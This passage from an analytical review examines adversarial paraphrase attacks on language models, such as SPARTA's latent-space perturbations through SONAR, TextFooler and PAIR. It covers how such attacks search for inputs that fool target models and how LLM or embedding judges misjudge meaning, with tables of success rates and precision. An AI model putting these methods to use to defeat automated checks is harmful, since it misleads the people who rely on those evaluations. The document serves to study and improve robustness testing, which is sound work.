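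*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* shows that this tolerance requires a larger code. The brittle version needed only 10 numbers to encode four tokens, while the robust version uses 128. Training randomly removed 15% of the numbers in the code and 15% of the input tokens, so the model had to store the same information in several places. The KL term had a weight of only 0.001, and free bits kept every dimension active.

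The robust decoder withstood noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each of its 128 input numbers. Such noise typically has a total length of about 3.4, so an attacker could take a random step of this size and usually get the same four tokens back.

Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, found that 16 vectors could hold a text of 512 tokens without any reconstruction errors. However, a diffusion model trained on such codes failed to write good text. They made the space more robust in three ways:

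- The decoder also had to reproduce BERT's internal vectors for the text, which carry information about each word's context.
- During training, they set 30% of BERT's vectors to zero or added noise to them, and the model had to recover the originals.
- They randomly set some of the numbers in the code to zero.

With these changes, the decoder reconstructed text almost perfectly even when the noise was as large as the codes' own variation.

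They also measured how far a generated code was from the code of its own decoded text, E(D(z)). In the basic model, the mean squared difference was 0.72, although the codes' components had a variance of only about 1. Barrault and colleagues saw a milder version of this in SONAR. On short stories, one model's predictions were on average 0.177 from the true next sentence's code, but 0.237 after decoding and encoding again. The distance reported for an attack can therefore differ from the distance between the codes of the two sentences. An attacker could get a more meaningful figure by measuring the latter, ‖E(D(z)) − E(x)‖, but SPARTA's penalty uses the position of μ itself.

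Meshchaninov and colleagues later trained the autoencoder and diffusion model together. They compared four latent spaces by decoding 101 evenly spaced points between the two codes for each of 100 pairs of texts. Letting the diffusion loss influence the encoder reduced the peak perplexity along these paths to about a third of its value in an otherwise identical model.

### Robust decoding and meaningful distance

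These methods improve reconstruction from imperfect codes and the fluency of text decoded from points between codes, but neither improvement requires nearby codes to produce sentences with similar meanings. A robust decoder has large cells, the regions in which every code gives the same sentence. Swapping the sentences in two cells of the same size and shape would leave the decoder just as robust, even if neighbouring cells then contained opposite statements.

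SONAR is an example, since retraining its decoder improved the copies without changing the arrangement of the codes at all.

An attack has to search longer to find the first new sentence when the cells are larger, and whether that sentence is a paraphrase depends on how the codes are arranged. Latent distances from two autoencoders are therefore not comparable, even when the attacks target the same model.

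*DiLaDiff* describes a more direct test of meaning. The researchers decoded the same code ten times with different random choices, then compared how similar the ten sentences were to each other with how similar they were to sentences from a different code. They concluded that the code carries semantic information and the decoder adds variation. The test shows that the code influences the meaning, but it doesn't measure how the meaning changes over a short step in the latent space.

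*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests short-range meaning more directly, although for sentence encoders rather than complete autoencoders. It compares each sentence with a negated version and a noisy copy. A good encoder should place the noisy copy nearer to the original, because only the negation changes the claim. One encoder mostly did so on one dataset, with a small overlap. In another case, the negated sentences were nearer than the noisy ones, so a search for the closest rewording would have tended to find a contradiction first. The method also separated negations from noise less well as sentences got longer.

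## Judging whether decoded sentences keep their meaning, 2018–2026

A decoded sentence can be close to the original in latent space and still have a different correct answer, so a person or a program has to compare the two sentences. Researchers first asked small groups of people, as in the 2018 pilot study of 20 SNLI pairs. They later relied on automatic similarity scores, and many now use language models as judges. All of these methods make mistakes, and an attack that tries many sentences is likely to find some that are misjudged.

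### What to ask people

People in the 2018 pilot judged whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that this question favours attacks, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which kept ten of the sentence's 13 words but removed the praise.

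They instead highlighted the changes and asked whether these preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected 10 answers for each of 100 successful attacks per combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28, which is closest to "not sure". On average, only about 5 of the 10 judges chose the most common answer, so one or two opinions per sentence are not enough.

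### Success rates under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues tightened the checks in TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors of the whole texts, and rejected any change that added an error flagged by a grammar checker. They chose 0.98 by asking people about sentences that passed at five different thresholds. The attack targeted BERT.

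| Data | Success with the original checks | Success with the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. The grammar check contributed little to the fall in success, since removing it raised success rates by at most 2 percentage points. Without the stricter word check, success rates were between 53% and 87%.

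TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, but TextFooler used looser checks. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict checks to both search methods, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed about 160 times as many queries.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects harmless rewordings. Estimating the valid share directly requires people to read the successful attacks.

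### Success rates after a human check

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. Five annotators with excellent English then scored up to 100 of the successful attacks per setting for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. An attack passed if its average score was at least 2.5.

The table compares two similarity checks used in the attack. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), TextFooler's default, is a general-purpose encoder. Herel and colleagues' own encoder, SPE, averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data.

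| Data | USE: reported success | USE: success after human check | SPE: reported success | SPE: success after human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

With USE, annotators accepted 43% of the successful attacks on Rotten Tomatoes but only 8% of those on Yelp. According to the abstract, up to 70% of such examples should be discarded, but by these figures the share on Yelp is 92%. Even these acceptance rates may be too high, because the instructions asked whether the sentences had "similar meaning", close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against, and told annotators to ignore grammatical errors.

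A strict threshold can also reject many attacks that pass a human check. With USE as the encoder and the stricter checks of Morris and colleagues, the attack succeeded on only 0.3% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The loose version had a success rate of 41.5% even after the human check.

SPE's advantage probably comes from its training data, which include SNLI and two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment. When a changed review gets a new label from the target model, it passes SPE only if the seven classifiers still represent it much like the original. This is similar to checking the target model against other classifiers, which is useful for sentiment but may not help with tasks unlike those in the training data.

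### What similarity scores miss

A typical automatic check uses a separate sentence encoder e and accepts a new sentence x′ if

cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that such a check should reject but may not: attaching a modifier to the wrong noun, swapping subject and object, and adding or moving a negation.

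Similarity measures often fail on opposites. Herel and colleagues found that the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty", which they count as a change that keeps the meaning, scored 0.89, so no threshold can accept the second pair and reject the first. They blame training based on context, the same problem that led Yuan and colleagues to add an antonym check to T-PGD.

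BERTScore, which compares individual token vectors, can also give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings. *VAGUE* (2024) reports a score of 0.939 for "open the window" and "close the window". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) states that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic and leaves out negation. An encoder can therefore agree well with standard similarity ratings and still fail to detect negation.

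Automatic similarity metrics can also miss changes in word order. *PAWS* (2019), a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, includes "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Averaging word vectors gives this pair a similarity of exactly 1. *BERTScore* (2019) reports that most automatic metrics distinguished ordinary duplicate questions from different ones reasonably well, but performed almost at chance on pairs like the flight example.

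Sentence encoders can also miss changes in numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders with questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The test requires comparing the sizes of numbers, which is harder than noticing that a number has changed, so it doesn't directly measure how often "grew by 2%" would pass as a paraphrase of "grew by 20%".

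SONAR's decoder alters numbers easily, which matters for attacks through SONAR. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a test that added random noise with a length of about 0.03 to the code of a sentence giving a cost range of "$7.7 to $87 million". None of the ten decoded versions kept that range, and the new ranges included $77 to $87 million and $7,700 to $8,700. Some of these errors could come from SONAR's ordinary reconstruction, since the published results don't include a version decoded without noise.

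Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but also rejects many more real paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a strict setting at which about 92% of the accepted pairs were real paraphrases, but the judge accepted only 6.5% of the real paraphrases in the test set. It rejected 316 of them and wrongly accepted 2 other pairs, which means it accepted only about 24 pairs in total.

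### Language models as judges

A language model can process both sentences together and apply written instructions, which a cosine threshold can't do. Some recent attacks count a success only if a language model labels the new input equivalent to the old one. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this rule to attacks on question answering.

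Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, assembled ten datasets to test paraphrase judges. Some contain only paraphrases, some contain none, and three contain both. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model three prompts that differed only in how they described a paraphrase:

| Question to the model | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected | Errors on 338 very similar pairs | Overall error |
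|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these "paraphrases"? | 9.3% | 11.8% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Are these "semantically equivalent"? | 1.2% | 41.0% | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| Are these "expressing the same content"? | 1.6% | 36.4% | 39.1–41.7% | 25.7% |

The lower figure in the last row's range comes from a version of the prompt with four worked examples. The first prompt had the lowest overall error but did worst on the very similar pairs, which most resemble attack sentences. Only 32% of those 338 pairs are paraphrases, so a judge that always answered "no" would have made fewer errors on them than any of the prompts.

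All three prompts accepted "The threat that was coming was not from sleeper cells" as a paraphrase of "Sleeper cells were the only threat of any significance", which contradicts it. All three also rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster". People find the very similar pairs hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 56 of the 338, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.63, where 1 is perfect.

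The model is small and old by current standards, and newer judges often agree more closely with people. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with humans 94% of the time on whether meaning was preserved. But if nearly all the pairs were good paraphrases, a judge that accepted every pair would also score highly. On a five-point scale of paraphrase quality, GPT-4o gave the same score as the rounded human average 83% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.447.

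### The judge behind SPARTA's success rates

Zinkovich and colleagues started from the best overall prompt in PARAPHRASUS and improved it. Their version has ten worked examples and a five-point scale, and they accept only a score of 5. They also added a filter that rejects changes to capitalisation or final punctuation, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.825. The judge is Qwen3-32B, and the similarity comes from the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

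To test these steps, the researchers labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries themselves and discussed unclear cases. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are valid, recall is the share of valid pairs that the judge accepts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with 111 valid pairs.

| Judge | Accepted | Valid among accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
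|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 223 | 107 | 0.480 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| Better prompt | 198 | 105 | 0.530 | 0.946 | 0.680 |
| Better prompt and both filters | 140 | 94 | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.749 |

Accepting all 310 pairs would give an F1 of 0.527. The two filters removed 47 invalid pairs but also 11 valid ones. Since the formatting filter had already removed changes in capitalisation and punctuation, the remaining 46 invalid pairs must have had other faults.

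At this precision, about 67 of every 100 accepted attacks would be valid. The test had only 140 accepted pairs, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 75. The estimate of 67 may also be slightly high, because Zinkovich and colleagues chose the cosine threshold using the same 310 pairs.

Even with the best prompt, a language model judging alone can still accept a paraphrase that reverses the meaning. PAIR rewrote a query for "the youngest person" as one for whoever would be "closest to the beginning" if everyone lined up in order of birth, which describes the oldest person. Zinkovich and colleagues present the example as too wordy and report that language models rate such paraphrases as valid.

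### Why precision may differ by method

If the precision of 0.671 applied to every attack, SPARTA's success rate against LISA 7B on LLM-Seg40K would fall from 42.4% to about 28%, and the simple paraphrase's rate would fall from 25.1% to about 17%. These are rough lower estimates, because another candidate for the same query may be a valid success even when the reported sentence is invalid.

But precision may well vary between attacks. If it were, hypothetically, 0.55 for SPARTA and 0.95 for the simple paraphrase, both would have a corrected success rate of about 23% or 24%. Zinkovich and colleagues don't report precision by method, and the sample would give only a rough estimate of it. The sample includes 30 short pairs that scored 5 from each of five sources, and 60 long pairs with the same score, which were chosen because PAIR often produced long riddles. These proportions don't match those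 among the attacks counted as successes.

Qwen3-32B, the judge, also wrote the simple paraphrases and PAIR's queries, and it may rate its own style more leniently than SONAR's. This would favour the methods that SPARTA beat. If SPARTA had more candidates per query, however, that would favour SPARTA.

### Searching against an imperfect judge

Testing more candidates gives an attack more chances to find a weakness in the target model, but also more chances to find a mistake by the judge. Suppose the target model never makes an error, every candidate changes the correct answer, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such candidates as keeping the original meaning. Each candidate then has a 2% chance of being a false success, counted as a successful attack even though the model answered correctly. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 18% with 10 candidates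 and 87% with 100.

A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack keeps only the most damaging accepted sentence. Suppose a judge accepts ten queries about a spoon. Nine are valid and lower the IoU by 15%, while the tenth refers to the dessert instead and lowers it by 100%. The judge's precision on these queries is 90%, but the attack reports only the tenth, which is invalid. SPARTA keeps the accepted query with the largest relative drop in IoU, so its reported attacks could have lower precision than a random sample of accepted queries.

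Herel and colleagues' results on Yelp fit this pattern, since the search used USE as its check and people rejected 92% of the successes. The reviews' length may be part of the reason. A long review offers many words to replace, and replacing a few may barely change the vector of the whole text. Herel and colleagues didn't separate the effect of length from that of selection.

However, a longer search doesn't always lower quality. In the comparison by Morris and colleagues, people rated the sentences from the genetic algorithm no worse than those from TextFooler (4.11 against 4.06 under the strict checks), even though the genetic algorithm searched for much longer. Both methods could only swap words for very close synonyms, a restriction that sentence decoders don't have, so there were few bad candidates for a longer search to find.

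Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. For ten judges this gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Requiring all judges to agree does reduce false acceptances, but a search can still succeed with a sentence that fools them all.

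### Filtering for a test or for a guarantee

One reply to these problems is that finding a model's faults doesn't require a perfect judge. A developer can generate many candidates, filter them, and have people read those that pass. At a precision of 0.671, the readers would need to check about 149 sentences to find 100 valid attacks. Each valid attack reveals a real error by the target model, however many invalid ones the search also produced.

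This reply is sound if people check the sentences that the attack reports. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how models respond to paraphrased questions, filters its paraphrases thoroughly. Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs, and the results stayed consistent when the researchers kept only paraphrases that every language-model judge accepted. But checking a random sample of paraphrases would not be enough for an attack that reports only the most damaging paraphrase for each input.

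Human raters also need a clear standard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares language-model judges with a held-out human rater on three software-engineering benchmarks and finds that the best judges did worse than the human overall. It also warns that combining raters' labels into one hides how much people disagree. Zinkovich and colleagues settled unclear cases by discussion and report no such human baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their judge and a perfect score comes from disputed cases.

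Invalid sentences do more harm when developers train on them, since each may carry the wrong label. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's 7,382 successful attacks to a training set of film reviews, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly, while adding the 825 attacks that passed the strict checks raised accuracy slightly. Neither set made the model significantly more robust to new attacks.

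Filtering alone can't guarantee that attack sentences are valid paraphrases or that the target model is robust. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that neither SPARTA nor the attacks they compared it with can guarantee valid paraphrases, and they suggest building validity into the generation step. A guarantee of robustness would also have to cover the valid rewordings that the judge rejects, about 15% of the valid ones in their test, and those that the search never tries. Even if people read 300 randomly chosen attack sentences and found them all valid, up to about 1% of such sentences could still be invalid, and the rewordings that the attack missed would remain untested.
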